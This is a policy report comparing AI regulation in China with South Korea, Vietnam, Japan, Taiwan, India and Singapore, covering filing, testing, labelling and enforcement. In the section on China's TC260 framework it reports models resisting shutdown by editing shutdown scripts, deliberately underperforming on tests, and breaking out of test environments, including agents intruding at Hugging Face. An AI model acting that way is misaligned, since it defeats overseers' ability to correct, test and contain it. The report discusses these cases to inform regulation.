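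| Training-data checks | Generative AI measures, August 2023, and standard GB/T 45654 (voluntary) | Content, privacy and copyright |
| Tests of answers | GB/T 45654 (voluntary) | Content |
| Security assessment and filing | Generative AI measures and the 2022 rules on algorithms | Content |
| Labels on output | Labelling measures, September 2025 | Passing off AI content as human |
| Incident reports | Cybersecurity incident measures, November 2025 | Hacking and network failures |
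| Inspection and penalties | Generative AI measures, Cybersecurity Law and privacy law | Breaches of the rules above |

An ethics committee has to review the project before work starts, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. A company can pay an outside centre to do the review, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). When the measures came out, government institutes were still planning the standards for what reviewers should look for.

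The start-up then filters its training data for forbidden material. Under an earlier version of GB/T 45654, issued in February 2024, developers were to reject a whole source if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful.

To test the answers, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and every language and type of output the service offers. It has to update the bank at least once a month, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics. Under the 2024 version, testers drew 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and could refuse no more than 5% of those on a permitted list. The 5% limit prevented a developer from passing by making its model refuse almost everything.

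The start-up submits its assessment through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the national office completes the filing. If a travel agency builds an app that simply calls the start-up's filed model, the agency only has to register the app locally. Both companies must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

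MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) records totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. Filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. The CAC does not publish how many applications it rejects or how long companies wait, so the growing list is weak evidence that filing has become easy.

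Once the chatbot is open to the public, its output needs a visible label and another in the file's metadata. A chatbot designed for continuous emotional companionship also falls under rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. These would bar the start-up from offering minors a virtual partner or relative, and require a parent's consent for users under 14.

Officials can inspect the service and ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. If the start-up discovers illegal output, it must stop the output, adjust the model and report the problem. It must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the provincial regulator within four hours, or within one hour if critical infrastructure is involved.

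Penalties depend on which law the company breaks. Privacy violations can cost up to 50 million yuan (about $7.5 million) or 5% of the previous year's revenue, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties* (2025). The draft amendment to the Cybersecurity Law raised that law's maximum fine to 10 million yuan. Regulators can also suspend or close a service for serious offences. In September 2025 the police penalised a company that supplied AI training data for processing facial images without first assessing the privacy risks. Enforcement became stricter in 2026, mainly over labelling, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

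### What the checks leave out

None of these steps requires a test like the British and American test of Kimi K3, so a model that is very good at breaking into computers could pass them all. Z.ai voluntarily delayed GLM-5.3's release for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills.

The rules also apply mainly when a service opens to the public. The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to people in China. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and let it write code on the company's own servers for months before filing. It can also publish the weights without filing. The filing system was not designed to catch a model that evades its developer's control during internal use.

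The ethics reviews take place before a project begins, which is early enough to help. But the company chooses its own committee or pays for an outside one, and nobody knows at that stage what the finished model will be able to do.

### How catastrophic risk entered policy

Extreme risks entered Chinese policy mainly through technical advisers. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance and has published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* every September since 2024. All three versions are guidance, so a company that ignores them breaks no law. They differ most on these points:

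| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | AI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons | Terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge, so developers should remove it from training data | Attackers can order complex cyberattacks in plain language |
| Open models | No substantial discussion of published weights | Flaws spread to models built on them, and criminals can train malicious versions | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
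| Loss of control | Future AI might replicate itself and seek power | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; people need a way to switch AI off | Some models have already resisted shutdown or hidden their abilities from testers |

Version 1.0 treated loss of control as a future possibility that could not be ruled out. Version 2.0 made preventing it a governing principle and suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Its advice on open models was much more limited. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the committee's only remedy was to assess more carefully how flaws spread.

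TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now describes incidents that have reportedly happened, in which models edited or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and broke out of test environments into real computer systems. The breakouts presumably include the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face. The committee also warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement, and that an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack a network.

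Version 3.0 describes the weaknesses of open models alongside those of closed models, whose developers set the safety rules alone and make them hard for outsiders to check. This comparison is consistent with the government's support for open release, although some Chinese scholars want the state to restrict the most dangerous models.

The most practical advice in Version 3.0 is in its appendix on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026) compares the approach to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person approves risky actions, and the operator cancels an agent's credentials when the agent is no longer in use. Version 3.0 also sets out five grades of risk and a way for companies to try new products under supervision, with exemption from liability under certain conditions.

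Politicians took up the subject later than the committee. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). An analyst in DigiChina's *Forum* calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but doubts whether China's leaders mean the same problem as Western safety researchers. According to AI Safety in China, a large state-affiliated think tank had earlier accepted that advanced AI might escape control, but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

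American progress seems to have made the dangers of AI feel more immediate to Chinese officials. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard (2026). Two weeks earlier a CAC official had called for vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. A rival's strong model can thus prompt more safety work as well as racing. But Chen is worried about foreign models attacking China, which is a stronger reason to improve cyber defence than to restrain Chinese developers.

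The frameworks matter mainly because they lead to standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of them, on labelling, were in force by autumn 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee began recruiting organisations to write a standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States. So far China has done this for labelling, but not for tests of dangerous capability.

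### An AI clause, rules for agents and a promised law

The amended Cybersecurity Law, binding since 1 January 2026, covers AI safety for the first time. Its AI clause supports research, algorithms and computing infrastructure, and calls for better ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety supervision, according to People's Daily's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025), which describes the draft. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the clause gives companies no detailed duties. It serves mainly as a legal basis for later rules.

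In May 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the state planning agency issued a policy on AI agents. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under it, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions, and users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes a tiered system in which agents in fields such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk fields rely on self-regulation.

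The policy is best treated as an official plan that is not enforceable on its own, because most of it depends on standards and procedures that the government has yet to write. News reports nonetheless call it "rules". The plan also promotes AI agents by approving 19 uses for them and encouraging the state to buy them.

In July 2026 the national standards authority approved a project to draft a binding standard called "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications". The CAC is in charge, and the lead drafters are China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency centre. Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) says the standard will turn general red lines into technical requirements that testers can check, and will support decisions about market access. It covers agents offered to the public, so an agent a laboratory uses only for its own research would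 apparently fall outside it.

A month earlier the market regulator had published seven standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another and use tools. It plans to make the standard on identity codes mandatory, according to etnet's *智能體互聯國家標準發布* (2026). Identity codes would help investigators find out whose agent caused an accident, but would not prevent accidents.

On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the planning agency said the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for models from development to use. Developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* adds that companies would get transition periods and that officials would review the rules regularly. A duty to disclose incidents would improve safety if it covered failures inside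 laboratories, which outsiders seldom hear about. None of this is binding, because no draft has been published.

The timing of a national AI law is uncertain. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026. In May, a vice minister of justice promised progress, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Three groups of legal scholars have written model laws, the latest a 13-page text from Nanjing University that leaves the details to regulators. But two articles in state media in April argued that a single AI law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. After the 2023 measures, the CAC preferred to work through standards, as Geopolitechs observed when version 2.0 came out.

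### Promotion and control in the same hands

The Chinese government also wants its AI Plus initiative to bring agents and new devices past 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, or 42.8% of its population, according to *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (Zhang, 2026). That was well over twice as many as a year earlier. The user count isn't directly comparable with the targets, which also cover devices, but it gives some idea of the pace officials want.

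Wang Ruomeng also said the planning agency will extend AI Plus, starting with dangerous or tiring jobs such as mining and disaster relief. It will set up national test bases in fields such as energy and medicine, and write plans for each major industry (IT之家). The agency is therefore responsible for spreading AI, and it also announced the comprehensive law that would restrain it.

Several other bodies have a share of the work:

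- **The CAC** runs filing, guides TC260 and is responsible for the agent standard. The same office also serves a Communist Party commission on cybersecurity, so it has both state and Party duties.
- **The industry ministry** led the ethics measures and oversees much of the industry that has to follow them.
- **The planning agency** (the National Development and Reform Commission) runs AI Plus and reviews foreign purchases such as Meta's deal for Manus.
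- **The commerce ministry** controls exports, including the proposed licences for large models.
- **The National Data Administration** writes rules on the use and sale of data.

Their work overlaps. In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began building its own safety benchmark because, it argued, existing frameworks did not meet the need. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The CAC's standard has the same number, so the ministry may well be building a second test for much the same list, and a company could end up taking both. The benchmark does include attempts to break a model's safeguards, but dangerous capability is not among its six headings, which include content, fairness and privacy.

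Divided control has some advantages, since one agency may notice what another has missed, and a company finds it harder to win over five regulators than one. But no agency is clearly responsible for capability testing. The CAC has the filing system, the industry ministry has closer ties with developers, and the security services know the most about cyberattacks. A comprehensive law could settle which body is responsible, which may be one reason it is taking so long.

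Companies also influence the rules. China Mobile is helping to write a standard for AI agents in a market where it competes, and has presented its role as proof of its technical standing. Regulators also adjust drafts that companies would struggle to follow. The first version of the rules for AI companions required a person to take over a conversation if a user seemed suicidal. The final version requires the provider to take "necessary" measures and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Industry did not get everything it wanted, because regulators also tightened the protection of children.

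The National Data Administration offered developers another concession in a draft of 26 November. Following the law and taking reasonable precautions against harmful output could reduce or remove an AI company's liability, according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則* (2026). Such a rule would reward only the precautions that regulators ask for, which today would mostly concern content.

### Did the rules slow Chinese companies down?

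China's rules on generative AI slowed the release of chatbots at first. The Standard reports that companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) finished its measures. The search company Baidu showed its Ernie Bot in March but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, about two weeks after the measures took effect. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment notes that the testing requirements also pushed some companies away from generative AI altogether.

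China's AI industry still closed much of the gap with America's. Stanford's 2026 AI Index counted 35 notable Chinese models and 59 American ones in 2025, and the best Chinese models are now months behind the frontier. Mint quotes Sheehan as concluding that well-designed regulation can reduce harm and still leave companies "the freedom to compete and to win".

China's record shows that binding regulation does not have to ruin a country's AI industry. It is weak evidence that the rules did not hold companies back, because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without them. Rankings also leave out the projects that companies abandoned in 2023. Baidu's five-month wait to launch its model was about as long as the lower estimates of China's current lag behind the United States, although a company can keep training its next model while it waits.

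These rules may have slowed Chinese developers only a little, for several reasons. They apply at launch, whereas a developer's lead depends mostly on training. They bind every company that serves the Chinese public, so none could win users at home by skipping the tests, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. The rules resemble the common rule in Gan's model, which slows all competitors together, except that China's rules cover only services offered to the public in China. Chinese developers could also publish weights for foreign users without filing. The content tests were probably a minor burden compared with the shortage of advanced chips.

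Alibaba and Tencent can afford the cost of compliance more easily than a start-up can. DeepSeek and Moonshot show that newcomers could manage it, but looking only at successful firms doesn't show how many others could not. Lu Wei's claim that security safeguards innovation has some merit, because clear limits reduce the risk of building a business that Beijing later bans. But China's AI industry could just as well have caught up despite the rules.

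None of this shows how much of a burden testing for dangerous capabilities would be. Those tests would apply to the strongest models, use scarce compute and expert staff, and might delay a release just as a rival is about to overtake. That would be a much heavier burden on a company than a bank of 2,000 questions. But the events of 2023 do show that the government can hold back an entire industry's launches for months when it wants to.

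### Whose safety the system protects

Critics mainly object that the Chinese system protects the Party's control of information in the name of safety. The China Media Project notes that the standard lists violations of "core socialist values" first among its 31 risks. An organisation that helped draft the standard also helped write sample questions to accompany it. Those questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

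The group put similar questions to three Chinese models in English. When asked for exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture, models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some, along with government-sponsored ones. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had ever democratised. The questions were too few to measure how common such answers are, but the answers are what one would expect from models that have to pass these tests.

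Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the Party's controls reach people outside China when other countries adopt Chinese models. Companies that run an open model can retrain it to remove some of these controls, as they can with other safeguards, but many users will not know that they need to.

The criticism is right about the priorities of the binding rules. Sheehan and Singer, who take Chinese concern about catastrophic risk seriously, agree that controlling political content has been the main reason for these rules. Even version 3.0 of the framework groups very different concerns together. It lists foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips among the dangers inherent in AI, and an appendix makes respect for national sovereignty a principle of trustworthy AI.

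But the government could use the same system for better purposes. The CAC knows who offers AI to the public, can demand test results before launch and can stop a service that fails. Few other governments have all of that in place. Adding a test of hacking ability to China's filing requirements would be a much smaller legal step than creating a licensing system from nothing elsewhere. TC260 has already described the dangers, and the think tank that ranked loss of control so low has also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

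This argument is fair on legal powers but weaker on skills. A question bank works because testers can spot a bad answer by reading it. To measure dangerous abilities, they need realistic tasks, a version of the model without its safeguards and enough time to rule out that it is holding back. TC260 itself reports that some models have done this. Testers would also need access to models before launch, including those that companies use only internally or whose weights they plan to publish. The filing system does not currently give them that access.

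The CAC's political duties would also make it an awkward judge of tests for severe risks. Chinese companies have promised to run such tests, but if the CAC makes the results a condition of filing, outsiders will want to know whether it blocked a model because it was dangerous or because its output was politically unacceptable. Publishing the methods and results of capability tests would help them tell. The agent standard will give an early indication of how regulators treat the two concerns, since its drafters have to decide whether a product can fail for what it does on a computer even if everything it writes is acceptable.

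## AI laws in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Vietnam, India and Singapore

Among these six countries, only South Korea and Vietnam have general AI laws with enforceable duties for companies. Japan and Taiwan have also passed AI laws, but these mostly set duties for the government. India and Singapore have issued guidance and rely on older laws for enforcement. None of the six requires a licence to train a model.

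| Instrument | Duties for AI companies | Compute threshold | Lead body | Penalty | Foreign firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Notices and labels; risk management for high-impact AI and very large models | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus two other conditions | Ministry of Science and ICT | Corrective order; fine of up to 30 million won (about $22,000) | Covered; large ones need a local representative |
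| Vietnam: AI law (in force March 2026) | Risk classification, labels and incident reports; conformity assessment for high-risk systems | None | Ministry of Science and Technology | Suspension or recall; government sets the fines | Covered; high-risk providers need a local contact |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act (passed May 2025) | Cooperation with government policy | None | AI Strategy Headquarters | None | No local representative |
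| Taiwan: Basic Act (promulgated January 2026) | Few direct duties | None | National Science and Technology Council | None | No local representative |
| India: governance guidelines (November 2025) | Voluntary | None | Ministry of Electronics and IT | None | Other laws apply |
| Singapore: model frameworks (since 2019) | Voluntary | None | IMDA | None | Other laws apply |

### South Korea's Basic Act

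South Korea's parliament merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024, during the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law (Choi, *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*). The law covers companies that develop AI and companies that build products on someone else's AI, but not their users. It also applies to foreign companies whose systems may affect people in Korea (Eichen, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*).

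Most companies will deal mainly with the transparency rules. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that providers must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated output. A machine-readable watermark is enough for most output, but people must be able to recognise the label on a deepfake. These rules do not cover AI that a company uses only internally.

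"High-impact AI" means systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in one of ten areas, including energy, healthcare, nuclear safety, hiring, loans and student assessment. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), has the full list. Companies decide whether their product qualifies and can ask the ministry to confirm. Companies whose product qualifies need a risk management plan, a way to explain the system's results, protection for users and human supervision, and they must keep the records for five years.

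The government reads this category narrowly. Officials said in January 2026 that it covered fully automated systems and that no service in Korea yet qualified (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). By September, companies had sent the ministry only about ten requests for confirmation, Seoul Shinmun reports.

The rules for very large models come closest to addressing catastrophic risk. They apply to models that were trained with a total of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, use cutting-edge technology and are likely to have a broad and serious effect on basic rights. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a risk management system and send the results to the science minister.

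In January the government believed that no model in the world met these conditions, although Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3 had already passed the compute threshold. Either the ministry did not accept such estimates or it thought Grok 3 was ruled out by the other two conditions, which are vague enough to give officials a lot of discretion.

The threshold also misses dangerous models trained with less compute, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which can be used for hacking. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that would cover the largest Chinese training runs.

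South Korea's national models fall on both sides of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. A firm in the national contest, with 1,000 B200s running at 40% of their peak speed, would need about three and a half years to reach it. The planned frontier programme would reach it in just over four months with 10,000 such chips, and sooner with the newer ones it intends to buy. The first Korean model subject to these rules could therefore be one that the government partly owns.

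Enforcement is light. The ministry normally starts with a corrective order, and it can fine a company up to 30 million won for ignoring it. Shin & Kim also list fines for failing to give users advance notice or to appoint a required representative.

The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least one year, until 22 January 2027 or later. The duties already apply, but during this period the ministry will investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life or human-rights violations.

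Much of the detail is in a decree, ministry notices and guidelines. Eichen notes that the guidelines are not legally binding. The ministry is revising the guidelines on high-impact AI and aims to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest.

### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers Vietnamese and foreign organisations involved in AI activities in the country. It distinguishes between developers, providers (who sell a system under their own name) and deployers (who use one in their work).

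A provider must classify its system as low, medium or high risk before launch. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's lives, health or rights, or the national interest. Medium-risk systems are those that could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. The provider must notify the science ministry of a medium- or high-risk classification through an online portal.

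A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements on risk management, data quality, records and human oversight. The provider can usually do this itself or hire an approved body, but the prime minister decides which systems need a certificate from an approved body. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact in Vietnam. If the system requires a certificate, the provider also needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

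After launch, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system that causes a serious incident, and report the incident to the authorities. Officials can also order a suspension or recall. During an inspection, they can demand technical files, activity logs and training data, but providers do not have to reveal source code or model parameters when explaining how a system works.

Under Vietnam's law, the deployer of a high-risk AI system must compensate anyone the system harms, even if the deployer followed every rule. The law makes exceptions for emergencies and for harm that victims deliberately caused themselves. The deployer can recover the money from the provider only if the two have agreed to this, so a hospital would have good reason to negotiate such a clause before buying a diagnostic system. By contrast, a lawyer quoted in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) says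 South Korea lacks adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI agent causes an accident.

Systems already operating when the law took effect on 1 March 2026 have a year to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. New systems get no grace period. The authorities can suspend an existing system during its grace period if it risks causing serious damage.

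The law leaves the size of fines to the government. Asia AI Policy Monitor gives a maximum of 2 billion dong (about $76,000), or 2% of revenue for serious violations, but the enacted text contains neither figure. The figures may come from an earlier draft.

### Promotion and guidance in the other four countries

Japan's AI Promotion Act sets national goals and creates an AI Strategy Headquarters led by the prime minister. It expects companies to cooperate with government policy but does not tell them how to test a model. The government relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure rather than penalties, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). A company that cares about its reputation or public contracts may respond to this pressure, but one with little business in Japan has less reason to.

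The cabinet adopted the accompanying Basic Plan in December 2025. According to Taiwan News, the plan prioritizes deploying AI quickly over constraining its development.

Taiwan's Basic Act sets out principles such as safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. The digital ministry is to develop a way to classify risks, and other agencies can then write rules for their own sectors. For now the law gives private developers few enforceable duties, so its effect on them depends mostly on what these agencies do.

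India's AI guidelines rely on existing laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, and include the principle of "innovation over restraint". They propose a group to coordinate policy across ministries. The guidelines are voluntary, but separate rules in force since February 2026 require online platforms to label realistic synthetic images, video and audio.

Singapore has published model frameworks for AI in general, for generative AI and, in January 2026, for AI agents. It also offers AI Verify, a set of testing tools. All of these are voluntary, but banks face more pressure. Asia AI Policy Monitor reports that Singapore's financial regulator consulted until January 2026 on guidelines for how it expects financial institutions to manage AI risks. To satisfy the regulator, banks may then demand test results from the companies that sell them models.

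### One foreign model in all six countries

Suppose an American company launches a general chatbot in all six countries in December 2026. It trained the underlying model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company has no office in any of the six countries, earns 2 trillion won (about $1.5 billion) a year worldwide and has 1.5 million daily users in South Korea.

In South Korea, the company must tell users that they are dealing with generative AI and label the output. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* notes that a logo or on-screen notice may be enough while the output stays inside the service, but images or video that users can download need clearer labels. The model has twice the threshold compute, so if it also meets the other two conditions, the company must send the ministry its risk assessments and a description of its risk management system.

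The company also needs a local representative. A foreign firm without a Korean office must appoint one if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won or an average of more than 1 million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year. If the company does none of this in December, the ministry will probably advise it. After the grace period, the company could receive a corrective order and then a fine of up to 30 million won.

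**Vietnam.** The amount of compute does not affect which rules apply. A chatbot that people could mistake for a human is at least medium risk, so the company must notify the ministry before launch, tell users they are talking to AI and put machine-readable marks on generated images, audio and video. A high-risk model also needs a conformity assessment and a local contact. The legal definition of high risk could include a model capable of serious cyberattacks, but the classification also depends on where and how widely people use it. Officials can fine a company that breaks the rules and suspend its service, and the grace period does not apply.

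**Japan.** The company can launch without notifying anyone. The government may ask how the company manages risks and may publicise problems, but it can't fine the company under the AI Promotion Act for refusing to answer.

Taiwan's AI Basic Act does not require companies to register chatbots or submit test results. Privacy, consumer and sector-specific laws still apply, with their own penalties.

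India's AI guidelines are voluntary. But a company whose chatbot is part of a platform that makes realistic images or audio must label them or risk losing its legal protection from liability for what users post.

In Singapore, a company can choose whether to use the government's AI testing tools. If it doesn't, it might lose a bank as a customer, and it could still face penalties under other laws, such as the country's privacy law.

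None of the six countries requires a developer to let the government test a model before launch. South Korea comes closest, but its ministry would receive the developer's own findings. The developer also decides which risks to look for, so a weak test could make a dangerous model look safe.

### What the safety institutes can do

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India have AI safety institutes that could check such findings, but none can force a developer to hand over a model or delay its release.

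Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside a state agency for information technology. It started with about 30 people, and the government has talked of expanding it to about 200, roughly the size of its British counterpart. Haggard and McKinney report that it now evaluates frontier models. The institute and the Cabinet Office have also hired a Tokyo start-up to build an environment for these evaluations, so its testing capacity still seems to be developing. The institute can test open-weight models freely but needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model in depth.

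South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 at a state electronics research institute, with plans for about 30 staff. The AI Basic Act gives it a legal foundation. The institute says that every six months it tests the performance and safety of every model in the national contest. This gives it unusually regular access to domestic models, though it is unclear whether a poor safety result could eliminate a firm. The science ministry, rather than the institute, receives developers' risk reports and issues orders under the act.

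Singapore's institute, which led the joint multilingual tests, is based at Nanyang Technological University and works with IMDA. India's institute assigns projects to universities and other partners instead of running them all in one central laboratory. Both can help develop tests, but neither has its own enforcement powers.

Vietnam's law lets inspectors demand records and training data that safety institutes can usually get only by agreement. But the law does not create a safety institute, and few people in the ministry may be able to interpret the logs that inspectors receive. Skilled testers in Tokyo or Singapore who could interpret such logs may be unable to get them.

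### How competition shaped the texts

Several of the laws are meant to promote the AI industry as well as regulate it. South Korea's law has 17 articles in its chapter on AI technology and industry, including provisions on start-ups, data centres and expansion abroad, and six articles on companies' duties (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), though the number of articles does not measure their importance. Vietnam's law creates an AI development fund, gives small firms vouchers for computing and promises AI businesses the highest incentives available under several other laws.

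Foreign industry groups tried to narrow South Korea's rules while the ministry was drafting the decree. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade group, wanted clearer limits on high-impact AI and a sharper division between the duties of developers and those of companies using their models. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, praised the support for industry but called the labelling rules and compute thresholds blunt. It recommended that regulators judge how systems perform rather than demand paperwork.

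*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry kept the decree largely as drafted and refused to suspend the duties, but conceded more to industry on enforcement by agreeing to suspend fines. The ministry said it wanted to give businesses time to prepare, which is a reasonable purpose for a grace period, but without fines nobody yet knows how strict it will be.

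Some of the complaints reflected real confusion. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about transparency (조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). One bill would make developers responsible for machine-readable labels and service companies responsible for visible ones. This would address part of CCIA's complaint without necessarily weakening the rule.

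In October the Federation of Korean Industries proposed 19 changes to South Korea's AI law and objected to treating AI used only inside a company like a service for customers. The objection makes sense for an office assistant that summarises meetings. But a general exemption for internal use would open the same gap as in China, whose filing rules do not cover a laboratory's internal use of a powerful model. The exemption would be safer if it excluded models above the compute threshold.

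Lawmakers have meanwhile proposed stronger rules. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes nine bills to amend the Basic Act, introduced between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety, which could include models below the compute threshold. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what their agents may do.

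These were still proposals in August, but the amendments South Korea has adopted mostly support the industry. Changes in force since July encourage public bodies to buy AI, and an October amendment makes it easier to find and share training data from government projects. In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said Korea was in no position to slow AI development and that he preferred to speak of responsibility for speed, Seoul Shinmun reports.

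On 6 November the presidential AI council adopted principles for future legislation. Under these principles, ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones and clarify companies' duties rather than add to them. They should act quickly if AI threatens people's lives or rights and current law cannot deal with it, but OhmyNews reports that the danger must be confirmed and the legal gap clear. This requirement may work for deepfakes, where early cases reveal the problem, but it is poorly suited to a danger whose first case could be a catastrophe.

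Vietnam's legislature also softened its AI law before passing it. It removed revenue-based penalties, cut the risk levels from four to three and did not require permission to operate high-risk systems, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025). One would expect such changes from a country competing for investment, but the changes alone do not show who asked for them or why. Vietnam's personal-data rules do include revenue-based fines, so its government doesn't object to them in general.

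Vietnam's AI law borrows many concepts from the EU's AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. Asia AI Policy Monitor argues that the Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese laws differ too much from the EU's to show a Brussels effect, in which other countries adopt EU rules. Both are partly right about Vietnam, which copied the EU's risk categories and conformity assessments but left out its compute thresholds and revenue-based fines.

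### Defence and national security

South Korea's Basic Act excludes AI for defence and national security. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the council's November principles call for separate legislation to fill this gap. The government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. Its 12 strategic areas include becoming a strong AI-based defence power, although the country has not yet written the law for military AI.

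Vietnam's law excludes activities carried out exclusively for defence, security or cryptography. A model built only for a security agency would therefore be exempt, but a company that sells the same model to an army and to the public should still be covered for its civilian business.

Testing a weapon or cyber defence system is no less important if a government has good reason to keep its details out of a public database. If South Korea's planned cybersecurity model counts as a national security system, the Basic Act's safeguards would not apply to it. A separate law could still require independent testing by people with security clearance, but South Korea had not set out such a requirement when it announced its plans in November.

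### How useful the new rules are

Taiwan News argues that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are abandoning AI guardrails, but Haggard and McKinney argue that South Korea and Japan are building the most practical framework for advanced AI.

The criticism is strongest on enforcement. The AI laws in Japan and Taiwan set no fines for unsafe development, and South Korea's fines are trivial for a large developer. The South Korean government also said at the start that no existing model or domestic service fell under its law's main safety duties. Officials called these the world's first legal safety duties for frontier AI, but Kim Kyeong-man, a ministry official, defended the law more modestly: "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going."

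South Korea's law still has some value. The government now has a legal reason to ask for risk assessments, a contact for large foreign developers and experience with companies' questions. Parliament could raise the fines or lower the compute threshold without creating a new system. An Amazon cloud executive said South Korea was right to give guidance before enforcing the law (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). Amazon sells AI services and benefits from a delay in fines, but companies probably do comply better when they know what a rule requires.

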